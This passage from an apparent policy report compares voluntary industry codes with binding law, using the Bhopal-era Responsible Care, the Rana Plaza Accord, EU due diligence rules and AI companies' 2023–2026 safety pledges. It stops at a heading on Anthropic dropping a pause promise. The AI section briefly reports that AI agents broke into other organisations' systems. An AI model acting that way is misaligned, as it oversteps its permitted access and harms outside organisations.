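These findings suggest that companies will make cheap improvements fairly readily, but expensive ones only under pressure from something besides consumer goodwill. They don't show that voluntary efforts are worthless.

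### Why the rules stayed voluntary

Binding international duties for companies are hard to establish, partly because many countries are involved and no world legislature can bind them all. But governments have made enforceable international rules about multinational companies when they wanted to. Investment treaties gave companies rights that arbitrators could enforce against states. Western governments pursued those treaties while resisting binding duties for the same companies.

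The effort to ban bribery is a useful comparison with the UN code. In the 1970s the United States proposed a UN agreement against illicit payments, but Sauvant reports that few other governments strongly supported it. A 1977 law had already forbidden American companies to bribe foreign officials, so those companies had an interest in their foreign rivals facing the same restriction. The OECD countries eventually adopted a binding convention, which took effect in 1999. The convention had two advantages over the UN code. The most powerful country involved wanted it, and it covered one fairly well-defined act, while the code tried to cover almost all dealings between companies and host governments.

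Competition for investment also discouraged binding rules. A government that tightens its labour law alone may fear that factories will move to a neighbouring country. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) found some support for this fear in data on 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. When standards fell in other countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in the text of laws, which suggests that governments compete partly by enforcing their laws less strictly.

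However, foreign investment doesn't always lower standards. Mosley and Uno (2007), in *Racing to the Bottom or Climbing to the Top?*, studied 90 developing countries and found that those with more foreign direct investment tended to respect workers' rights more, while those more open to trade tended to respect them less. Vogel has also described a "California effect", in which companies adopt a large market's strict standards so they can sell there. A large market can therefore set a rule alone if companies can't afford to leave. Competition puts much tighter limits on a small country that relies on cheap exports.

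Organised business opposition clearly mattered for the Norms and continues in the treaty talks. The US Council for International Business and the International Organisation of Employers spoke at the 2025 session, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Day 2* (2025). Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears* complains that corporate lobbyists attend as "non-governmental organisations". It is less clear that business defeated the UN code, because by 1992 the developing countries had their own reasons to drop it.

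The people harmed by multinational companies are also scattered across many countries, and most can't vote where the parent company is based, so it is harder for them to press a legislature together. But concentrated harm was not enough to secure the code either. The Bhopal gas leak struck a single city during the negotiations, which still failed.

### Ruggie's case for starting without a treaty

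Ruggie thought business and human rights was too broad a subject for a single treaty to be practical. It includes labour law, environmental law, discrimination, investment and much else, and he expected any treaty covering all of it to be too abstract to be useful. He also pointed out that negotiations would take many years, and that enforcement would depend on the same governments that often failed to enforce their existing laws. In *Just Business* (2013) he argued that a non-binding standard could begin to change conduct sooner and give later laws something to build on.

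Ruggie did not think voluntary action was enough. The Guiding Principles call for a "smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures, and he was open to a narrower treaty on the worst abuses. He mainly argued that governments, companies and campaigners should first agree on what due diligence meant, so that a legislature could then require it without having to define it from scratch.

Critics answer that a voluntary standard can also delay a binding one. In 2014, opponents of the treaty argued that it would distract from the Guiding Principles, which were then only three years old. Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* (2026) calls the existing voluntary guidelines "woefully inadequate" to prevent and remedy abuses.

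Events have partly supported both sides. France, Germany and the European Union later wrote forms of due diligence into law, as Ruggie had hoped, while the treaty's supporters are still waiting for a final text. But most countries have passed no such law. The Guiding Principles gave willing legislatures a model to copy, but they did much less to persuade the others and could not compel them to act.

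## The chemical industry's self-regulation after Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, began leaking from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Thousands of people died that night and thousands more later from their exposure, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *More on EPCRA* (2021). A similar leak occurred the next year at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia.

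The Bhopal disaster led to two lasting responses in North America. Congress passed a law that made factories disclose their toxic releases, and the chemical industry adopted a safety code called Responsible Care.

### The disclosure law of 1986

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires businesses to tell state and local governments which hazardous chemicals they store and where, so that communities can prepare for a spill. Larger industrial plants must also report every year how much of each listed chemical they release. The EPA publishes these figures in a database that it describes in *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*.

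The law required plants to report their releases but did not limit them. The reporting requirement was enforceable. The U.S. Code set a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, and private citizens can sue a company that fails to file its release form.

### What Responsible Care required

Responsible Care began in Canada before Bhopal. In *Responsible Care*, Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) trace the programme to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979. Several members were reluctant to sign even that, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use it as a standard after an accident. After Bhopal, the association made signing a condition of membership. It then worked with a panel of outside experts and environmental and labour advocates to turn the statement into six detailed codes.

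Large companies wanted a shared code because the public judged them as a group. In the early 1980s Dow Canada found that people within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. A careful company could therefore suffer for a competitor's accident. The companies also hoped a code would head off stricter regulation.

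The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its own version of *Responsible Care* at the end of the 1980s and made it compulsory for its members, who produced most of the country's chemicals. The codes required plants to hold an emergency exercise at least once a year, investigate near misses as well as accidents, and review the safety of new facilities before starting them up.

The code required companies to measure the pollution each plant released, set priorities and keep reducing the total, but it did not say by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

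### From self-assessment to outside auditors

At first, members assessed themselves, each sending the association a yearly report, signed by its chief executive, on how far it had put the codes into practice. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox found that it had never done so. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason for the association's caution was antitrust law, which often restricts how competitors may punish one another.

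*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how the checks on member companies became stricter. In 1996 the industry's trade association added a voluntary peer review, which covered a company's management systems but not its emissions or whether it had broken the law. In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The scheme started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

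The auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants to check that it has a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems. The company does not have to reach any particular level of emissions to pass. It must renew its certificate every three years.

### Did members cut pollution faster?

Researchers could test the code because the disclosure law required non-members to report their releases too. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

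The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies that emitted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies.

After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. The gap was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. This comparison removes lasting differences between companies, but it could detect an effect only from the few that joined or left during the study.

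The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member's falling emissions are weak evidence that the code worked. Canadian members cut their emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999, but Moffet and colleagues attribute part of the fall to government reporting rules and legal targets.

Companies' reasons for joining could also distort the comparison, as with the Global Compact. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme.

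An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found no average reduction in pollution per employee at members' plants relative to comparable plants, and some calculations showed an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The final version, from 2013, covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress.

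This method assumes that pressure on one plant does not change pollution at the company's other plants. If Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, the assumption would be wrong, though this error would make the code look better than it was. The researchers also had no output figures for each plant and had to use employee numbers instead.

It is still uncertain whether the early code made companies pollute more, because the estimated effect varies so much with the method. But based on both studies, the code is unlikely to have reduced pollution much.

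### Better results on accidents

The same two economists found that the code did much more to prevent accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, their presentation of the research, describes these accidents as ones that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

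By one estimate, membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second estimate from the same study, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore unclear, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because accidents harmed them more. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and damage the whole industry's reputation, while the public may hardly notice routine emissions. Similarly, conditions at Nike's suppliers improved mainly when treating workers better also made the factory run better.

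### Did outside certification help?

When Lenox presented further research in 2002, the programme replied that it had already replaced the codes he had studied, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The objection was reasonable, and later researchers were able to test whether the new system worked better.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with other plants before and after certification became mandatory. They found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison across 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant change in the frequency or severity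 of accidents.

These results don't rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. But they make sense, because a Responsible Care auditor could certify a well-organised company whose emissions were still high. The auditors in the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, measured pollution itself.

### Why poor performers join

A code without penalties can appeal most to the companies that most need to improve. If outsiders can't tell members apart, a company with a bad record can benefit from the reputation of the good ones. After an accident, it can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem as adverse selection.

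After joining, a company may also become a free rider, leaving the expensive work of protecting the industry's reputation to the others. Every member benefits from that reputation but pays for its own improvements.

The finding that dirtier companies were more likely to be members fits this explanation, but it doesn't prove that they joined to protect their reputations, because they also had the most to learn from other members. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join in later years or that clean ones left to avoid the association, both of which might be expected if the code had become known as a refuge for polluters.

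The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also set standards for its members, but it had a way to deal with free riders because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish plants that ignored those standards. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the same approach might be harder to use elsewhere.

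King and Lenox concluded that a code may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Such outsiders need good information, and few industries have data comparable to the toxic release figures. For example, ratings of how well AI companies keep their safety pledges depend mostly on the companies' own documents and statements.

### How a code can forestall a law

A voluntary code can be worth its cost to companies even if it achieves very little, because it may make a stricter law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a contest between companies and consumers. Organising and lobbying for a law takes consumers time and money. If companies voluntarily cut pollution enough, consumers may decide that the further cuts a law would bring aren't worth the time and money.

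An industry can save money by adopting a voluntary code, even if the code does not improve safety. Suppose, hypothetically, that a law would cost the industry 100 and has a 60 per cent chance of passing, so the expected cost is 60. A voluntary code would cost 25 and reduce the chance of a law to 20 per cent. The expected cost would then be 25 for the code plus 20 for the possible law, or 45 in total, which is 15 less than without the code.

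The public may be worse off with the code. Suppose the law would prevent harm worth 200, and the code would prevent harm worth 30 if no law passed. Without the code, the law has a 60 per cent chance of passing, so the expected benefit is 120. With the code, there is a 20 per cent chance of gaining 200 and an 80 per cent chance of gaining 30, so the expected benefit falls to 64. The code would have to prevent harm worth at least 100, half as much as the law, for the public to lose nothing.

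The example also shows why members might cheat. If ten equal companies share the costs, each pays 2.5 for the code. If one company does nothing and this raises the chance of a law by one percentage point, that company saves 2.5 and its own expected cost from the law rises by only 0.1.

Maxwell and colleagues are more optimistic about forestalling a law, because consumers in their model stop pushing for one only when the voluntary improvement is good enough. That result depends on consumers knowing what companies have done. Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut toxic releases as the threat of regulation grew, using membership in conservation groups to measure that threat. If they are right, a credible threat of law can make voluntary action more effective, and a code that removes the threat may weaken its members' reason to comply.

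There is only partial evidence that Responsible Care forestalled regulation. In Canada, the industry cited the programme to argue against new rules and lobbied against parts of a stronger environmental law. Industry officials also credited the programme with making the government more willing to accept voluntary commitments on some issues, such as benzene emissions. In the United States, however, regulation kept growing. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002.

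### Can a code improve practice faster than a law?

Supporters argue that voluntary codes can spread good practice without waiting for a legislature. Responsible Care gave companies detailed advice, training workshops and regular meetings where managers could learn from one another. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted some version of it, while the UN had failed to agree on a code for multinationals. Government can be slow even after a law passes. Congress authorised an independent board to investigate chemical accidents in 1990, but the board did not start work until 1998, according to the EPA's *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years*.

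Voluntary codes aren't always faster than laws, though. Congress passed the disclosure law less than two years after Bhopal, before the American association had adopted Responsible Care. The law also covered companies that would never have joined a voluntary programme.

An industry code can also supply some of the content of later rules. A federal security rule from the 2000s, for example, let some chemical plants submit an alternative security programme in place of the government's standard plan. The growing overlap between Responsible Care and American regulation is weaker evidence of influence, since both dealt with the same dangers.

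Canadian courts can also give a voluntary practice legal force. A company charged with an environmental offence can often defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, which judges assess partly by what is normal in its industry. Moffet and colleagues therefore expected courts to hold chemical companies to something like the Responsible Care standard, even if they had never signed it. The lawyers who had worried about the one-page statement had reason to be concerned. However, when an Alberta court ordered a chemical company to improve its management in 1996, it required certification under a rival international standard rather than Responsible Care.

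## Garment factories after Rana Plaza, and the due diligence laws

Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing at least 1,138 people. Clothing brands had been sending auditors to their suppliers since the 1990s. The collapse led to a safety contract that trade unions could enforce against brands, and it strengthened the case for European laws requiring large companies to look for abuses among their suppliers.

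### What the auditors had not been asked to check

Rana Plaza was built in 2006 as six floors of shops and offices, on a former pond and without proper approvals. The owner later added more floors, and factories moved in with machinery too heavy for the structure. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) reconstructs the building's last two days. On 23 April, cracks appeared in the columns and officials ordered everyone out. The owner then announced that engineers had approved the building, and factory managers told their workers to come back. The next morning the power failed, diesel generators started on the upper floors, and the vibration brought the building down.

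Auditors had visited at least two of the factories, Phantom Apparels and New Wave Style, shortly before the collapse. They used the standard of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an audit scheme for retailers, according to *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017). The scheme's managing director said afterwards that its auditors were not building engineers and could not have found the structural problems (HuffPost, *Bangladesh Collapse Shows Safety Audit Shortcomings*). The German firm TÜV Rheinland had audited Phantom. *More for show than safety*, by the legal campaign group ECCHR, accuses the firm of also missing child labour and forced overtime, which a social audit is supposed to find.

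The Canadian retailer Loblaw provided about half of New Wave's work. Loblaw's auditor, Bureau Veritas, charged the factory $1,200 for a basic audit and offered one that covered the building's structure for $2,000 more. Loblaw chose the basic audit. In 2011 and 2012 the auditors reported 30 violations of Loblaw's code, including a missing factory licence, and sent photographs of the illegal floors. Neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up on the violations.

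More careful auditors would have helped only a little, because their instructions did not cover the main danger and their client ignored much of what they reported. What auditors are told to check matters just as much in proposals for outside audits of AI models.

Survivors and relatives of the dead sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario for about $2 billion. They argued that Loblaw had accepted responsibility for its suppliers' workers by adopting its code. A judge dismissed the case in 2017 without a trial and ordered the claimants to pay the companies more than C$2.3 million in costs. The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2018. It held that Bangladeshi law applied, that most of the claims were filed too late under that law, and that the rest were bound to fail, according to *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim*. Bureau Veritas owed the workers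 no duty regarding the building's structure because it had never agreed to inspect it, according to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*.

In this case the voluntary code created no duty to the workers, although the Canadian chemical companies' lawyers had feared that a judge would treat such a code as a legal standard. The court's reasoning may even encourage companies to keep their audits narrow, since agreeing to check more could increase their liability.

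### Earlier attempts at a binding agreement

Before Rana Plaza, a factory collapse in Bangladesh had killed 65 garment workers in 2005, and another building collapse had killed 22 people the next year. In 2010 unions and campaign groups gave brands a list of safety demands, starting with an urgent review of multi-storey factories. Talks followed, but most brands lost interest once public attention moved on from a fire that December.

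By 2012 the demands had become a draft agreement. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed it in March, and the German retailer Tchibo followed in September. The agreement needed more brands to take effect. Gap had contributed to the text but announced in October that it would rely on its own monitoring, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *History Bangladesh Safety Accord*. A month later a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory killed 112 workers, but no other brand signed.

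After Rana Plaza, the unions and campaigners revised the 2012 text and reissued it within two weeks. About 40 brands signed at first, including Loblaw, and 220 had signed by July 2015. The collapse created pressure to sign, and the unions could move quickly because they had a text ready. The Tazreen fire also had identifiable victims and a draft agreement waiting for signatures, but it did not have the same result. The much larger death toll at Rana Plaza probably made the difference, though it is hard to be sure from two cases.

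### How the Accord and the Alliance worked

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) set up a five-year programme covering all the signatories' suppliers in the country. Its steering committee had equal numbers of union and company members and a chair from the International Labour Organization. It chose a chief inspector who could not work for any brand, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of incompetence or misconduct.

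Inspectors had to give each factory a report within two weeks of a visit, and to publish it within six weeks with any repair plan. Brands had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines, and eventually stop buying from any that refused. The factory generally paid for the work, but brands had to negotiate prices and terms that made it "financially feasible" for the factory, or help in some other way, such as with a loan. If a factory closed for repairs, its workers were to keep their jobs and regular income for up to six months.

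Gap and Walmart led a group of mostly American brands that objected to the Accord being legally binding. In July 2013 they launched their own scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions | 29 brands, all but one from North America |
| Control | Unions and brands equally, with a neutral chair | A board of brands and outside experts; unions only advise |
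| Inspection reports | Public | Public |
| Help with repair costs | A binding duty on brands | No binding duty |
| Maximum yearly fee per brand | $500,000 | $1 million |
| What others can enforce | All the brand's obligations, through arbitration | Payment of fees |

The Accord and the Alliance often inspected the same factories, so they agreed on technical standards and accepted each other's inspections. Donaghey and Reinecke interviewed 69 people involved and concluded that competition with the Accord made the Alliance stronger than it would have been alone. For example, the Alliance added a rule against punishing workers who refused to enter a dangerous building, though only where the danger to life was imminent and serious. A factory that retaliated against a worker over safety lost the business of every Accord brand, while each Alliance brand could decide whether to keep buying.

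The Accord gave workers more say, but less than it was designed to. Union representatives had a right to join inspections, and Accord staff intervened when managers kept them out. But few factories had a functioning union, and in 2015 the government rejected 73 per cent of applications to register new ones. As a result, workers rarely took a genuine part in inspections.

### Repairs

In its final report, the Alliance said that 93 per cent of repairs were complete and that 428 factories had finished all the important items in their original plans, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. In mid-2018, the Accord put its own completion rate at about 85 per cent.

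This doesn't show that the voluntary scheme worked better, because the Accord covered many more factories. The Alliance had also suspended 97 factories by September 2016, compared with 41 for the Accord, and removing the slowest factories raises the average for the rest. Both schemes achieved far more than the audits before 2013, probably because they sent engineers, published the results and followed up on repairs. The Alliance is good evidence that companies can do this without a binding contract, at least when international attention is high and a stricter scheme is operating in the same country.

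### The arbitration cases

The unions used the Accord's enforcement clause twice, in July and October 2016. They accused two brands of failing to make suppliers meet repair deadlines and failing to ensure they could afford the repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. IndustriALL was one of the two union federations that brought the cases.

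The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) gives the official history of the cases. In September 2017 the three arbitrators ruled that they had jurisdiction and ordered that the brands' names stay secret. They scheduled a hearing for March 2018, but one brand settled in December and the other in January. According to IndustriALL, the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions. Both brands had met the terms of their settlements by June 2018.

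The $2 million is no more than about $13,000 per factory, and the settlement took about 15 months to reach. Secrecy also spared the brands much of the damage to their reputations. Because neither case reached a hearing, no arbitrator decided what "financially feasible" required of a brand. But the unions got money for repairs, while the Rana Plaza victims who sued in Ontario were told to pay legal costs. Because the brands had accepted specific duties in writing, the unions did not have to persuade a judge that a retailer owed a duty to strangers in another country.

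An enforceable contract can therefore fill a gap left by pledges and existing law. It needs a party with the right to sue and the money to do it, and here two international union federations had both. It also binds only those who sign and lasts only as long as they agree, so brands that preferred the Alliance could avoid arbitration.

### What replaced the two schemes

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. Some of its brands moved to a new body, Nirapon, which was to monitor 600 factories. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that Nirapon does not publicly name factories that fall short or recommend closing them, and that it leaves each brand to decide what to do about them. That is a step back from the Alliance, which published its inspection reports. The brands had less reason to match the Accord's standards once its first term was over and Bangladesh was getting less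 public attention.

More than 190 brands signed a second Accord in 2018. Since 2020 a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, has run the inspections, and factory owners now share control of it with brands and unions. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* describes the current contract, which took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for three more. The programme expanded to Pakistan in 2023. According to the International Accord, a record 300 brands had signed by September 2026, and they bought from more than 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers.

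### The French and German laws

The Accord covered fire and building safety in one industry and, at first, one country. Campaigners in Europe wanted a general duty that companies could not decline. The UN Guiding Principles, which had already set out the steps of due diligence, gave them a model.

France passed its duty of vigilance law in March 2017. It covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each must publish and carry out a plan to identify and prevent serious harm to people and the environment by its subsidiaries, subcontractors and regular suppliers. No regulator checks the plans, but a union or campaign group can give the company three months' notice and then ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can also claim compensation if they prove that a better plan would have prevented the harm.

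Parliament had included fines of up to €10 million, but France's Constitutional Council struck them down before the law took effect because the duties were too vague to punish companies for breaching them. This problem often arises when a voluntary standard becomes law. Broad wording lets companies in very different industries sign up to the same principles, but a company facing a fine needs to know what it must do.

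Germany chose a regulator to enforce its Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, passed in 2021. Since 2024 the act has applied to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. They must assess the risks in their own operations and among their direct suppliers every year, but must look at indirect suppliers only if they have specific signs of abuse. A federal office can fine the largest companies up to 2 per cent of yearly turnover and bar offenders from public contracts. The act did not give victims a new right to compensation. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to drop the reporting duty and keep fines only for serious violations.

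### The EU directive and how it shrank

The European Union adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024. It applies to companies only through the national laws that member states pass to implement it. Those laws must require a company to find and rank the risks to people and the environment in its own business, its subsidiaries and its chain of suppliers. The company must then try to prevent or end the harm, remedy harm it has caused, accept complaints, check whether its measures work and report on them.

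For a clothing retailer, this could mean noticing that a supplier rents space in a converted office block, paying for a structural survey, and agreeing on a repair schedule and a price that covers the work. The Accord required similar steps. But the directive requires only appropriate measures. It does not guarantee that the building will be safe or name an inspector to check it.

In February 2025, seven months after the directive entered into force, the European Commission proposed to narrow it as part of a package to simplify business rules. A first law postponed the directive's deadlines. The second, Omnibus I, passed the European Parliament in December 2025 and entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*.

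| | As adopted in 2024 | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | July 2029 |
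| Fines | Each country's maximum must be at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover | Capped at 3 per cent |
| Liability to victims | Common EU rules | Mainly national law |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |

The new thresholds may remove about 70 per cent of the companies originally covered, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026). The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* explains that the remaining companies can concentrate on their direct business partners when risks are equally likely or equally severe in several places. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but New Wave was a subcontractor, one step beyond Loblaw's direct supplier.

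The change to fines is larger than a drop from 5 to 3 per cent. Each country originally had to set its maximum fine at 5 per cent or higher. The new 3 per cent is a ceiling, as JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* reports. The penalty can still be serious, at up to €45 million for the smallest EU company still covered.

The loss of common liability rules matters most to victims. The original directive would have made European courts apply those rules even when another country's law would otherwise have governed the claim. If Loblaw had been a European company, this would have removed one of the main obstacles that defeated the case against it. Victims' chances will now depend more on which member state the company is based in.

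So legislatures can roll back commitments they have written into law. The directive was especially easy to cut because no company had to follow it yet. Businesses could already estimate its cost, but its supporters could not yet point to workers it had protected. The EU still has a binding rule, which it lacked before 2024, but the rule is much narrower than the original.

### Cost, box-ticking and withdrawal

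The cost of due diligence was the main argument for the cuts. For a large buyer, some of the checks are cheap. The structural audit that Loblaw turned down would have cost $2,000 more per factory, and the Accord's highest yearly fee would be roughly 0.03 per cent of turnover for the smallest EU company the directive still covers. Repairs cost much more, and the factories usually pay for them. Small suppliers may also have to answer long questionnaires from every customer, though the revised directive limits these requests, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I*. Cost is a stronger objection for suppliers than for the large companies the laws are aimed at, and limiting paperwork addresses it better than exempting most of those companies.

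Box-ticking is a more serious concern. Loblaw had a code, an auditor and a file of reports, so on paper it had done much of what due diligence requires. A court or regulator that checks only for such documents would reward the same behaviour. A Paris court went somewhat further in December 2023, when it ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its vigilance plan, partly because its account of the risks was too general to be useful. But the court declined to order specific measures against those risks. The Accord avoided much of this problem by setting deadlines for particular repairs, which an inspector could check by visiting the factory. That approach works better for fire doors and columns than for discrimination or union-busting, which are easier to hide.

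Critics also warn that companies will leave poor countries instead of improving conditions there. Bangladesh's experience is encouraging. The country's garment exports grew from $21.5 billion in 2012–13 to $26.5 billion in 2015, while the Accord and the Alliance were inspecting its factories. But the Accord required brands to keep up their orders from their main suppliers for two years, as long as the business remained viable. The due diligence laws have no such requirement. The EU directive originally treated ending a business relationship as a last resort, but a company can still choose not to start buying from a risky country, and regulators are unlikely to notice.

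## AI companies' safety pledges, 2023–2026

AI companies made their first joint safety pledges in July 2023, before their products had caused any disaster comparable to Bhopal or Rana Plaza. They have made several more since. The main American pledge of 2026 followed a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into other organisations' systems. None of the pledges carries a legal penalty, and some companies have rewritten their own promises.

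### The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 President Biden met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two months later those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight commitments on the safety of their models. The government still planned to regulate. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

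Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple followed in July 2024.

The July pledges applied only to models beyond the industry's frontier, but the September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model, a standard that made more sense for companies behind the frontier. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the pledges.

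The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments, and a company that broke one risked only its reputation. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside by turning the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests that used the pledges' own wording.

| Commitment | Tests | An example |
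|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities and other risks | 3 | Does the company use outside testers? |
| Share information about risks | 4 | Does it share information with government? |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? |
| Encourage outsiders to report weaknesses | 2 | Does it offer bounties or prizes? |
| Help people recognise AI-made content | 4 | Does it watermark images and video? |
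| Report on what models can and can't do | 7 | Does it publish safety evaluations? |
| Research risks to society | 4 | Does it take steps to protect children? |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | Does it support training for students and workers? |

Model weights are the numbers a developer produces by training a model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

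### What the compliance study found

The researchers gave each of the 16 companies a point for every test it passed, making 480 scoring decisions in total. To earn a point, a company had to have published evidence by the end of 2024 that it was doing what it had promised. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models.

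Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

These scores could be too low or too high. A company may guard its weights well and say little about it, since describing its defences could help a thief. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company could also earn a point by describing a good practice it did not follow consistently. The study is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders could check than of how many promises the companies broke.

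Some of the low scores also reflect badly designed pledges. Every company made the same eight promises, even those that largely did not develop models and so had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend pledges that are more precise, fit the company's business and require it to report its progress, for instance after six months.

It is even harder to tell whether the pledges changed what companies did. Chemical companies outside Responsible Care had to report their pollution, but AI companies that signed no pledge had no similar duty, so there was no good comparison group. The large developers that scored best may already have been doing much of what they pledged.

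### The Seoul commitments

The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding, because they included a promise to hold back a model that was too dangerous. The signatories also came from more countries, including China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

Each company was to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, though the Seoul text set no penalty for lateness. This was easier to check than most of the White House commitments, because it only required seeing whether a company had published a framework. METR counted only 12 companies with a framework in December 2025, so at least four of the original signatories were about ten months late by then.

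Companies that did publish a framework also had a good deal of freedom, because each wrote its own and could amend it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

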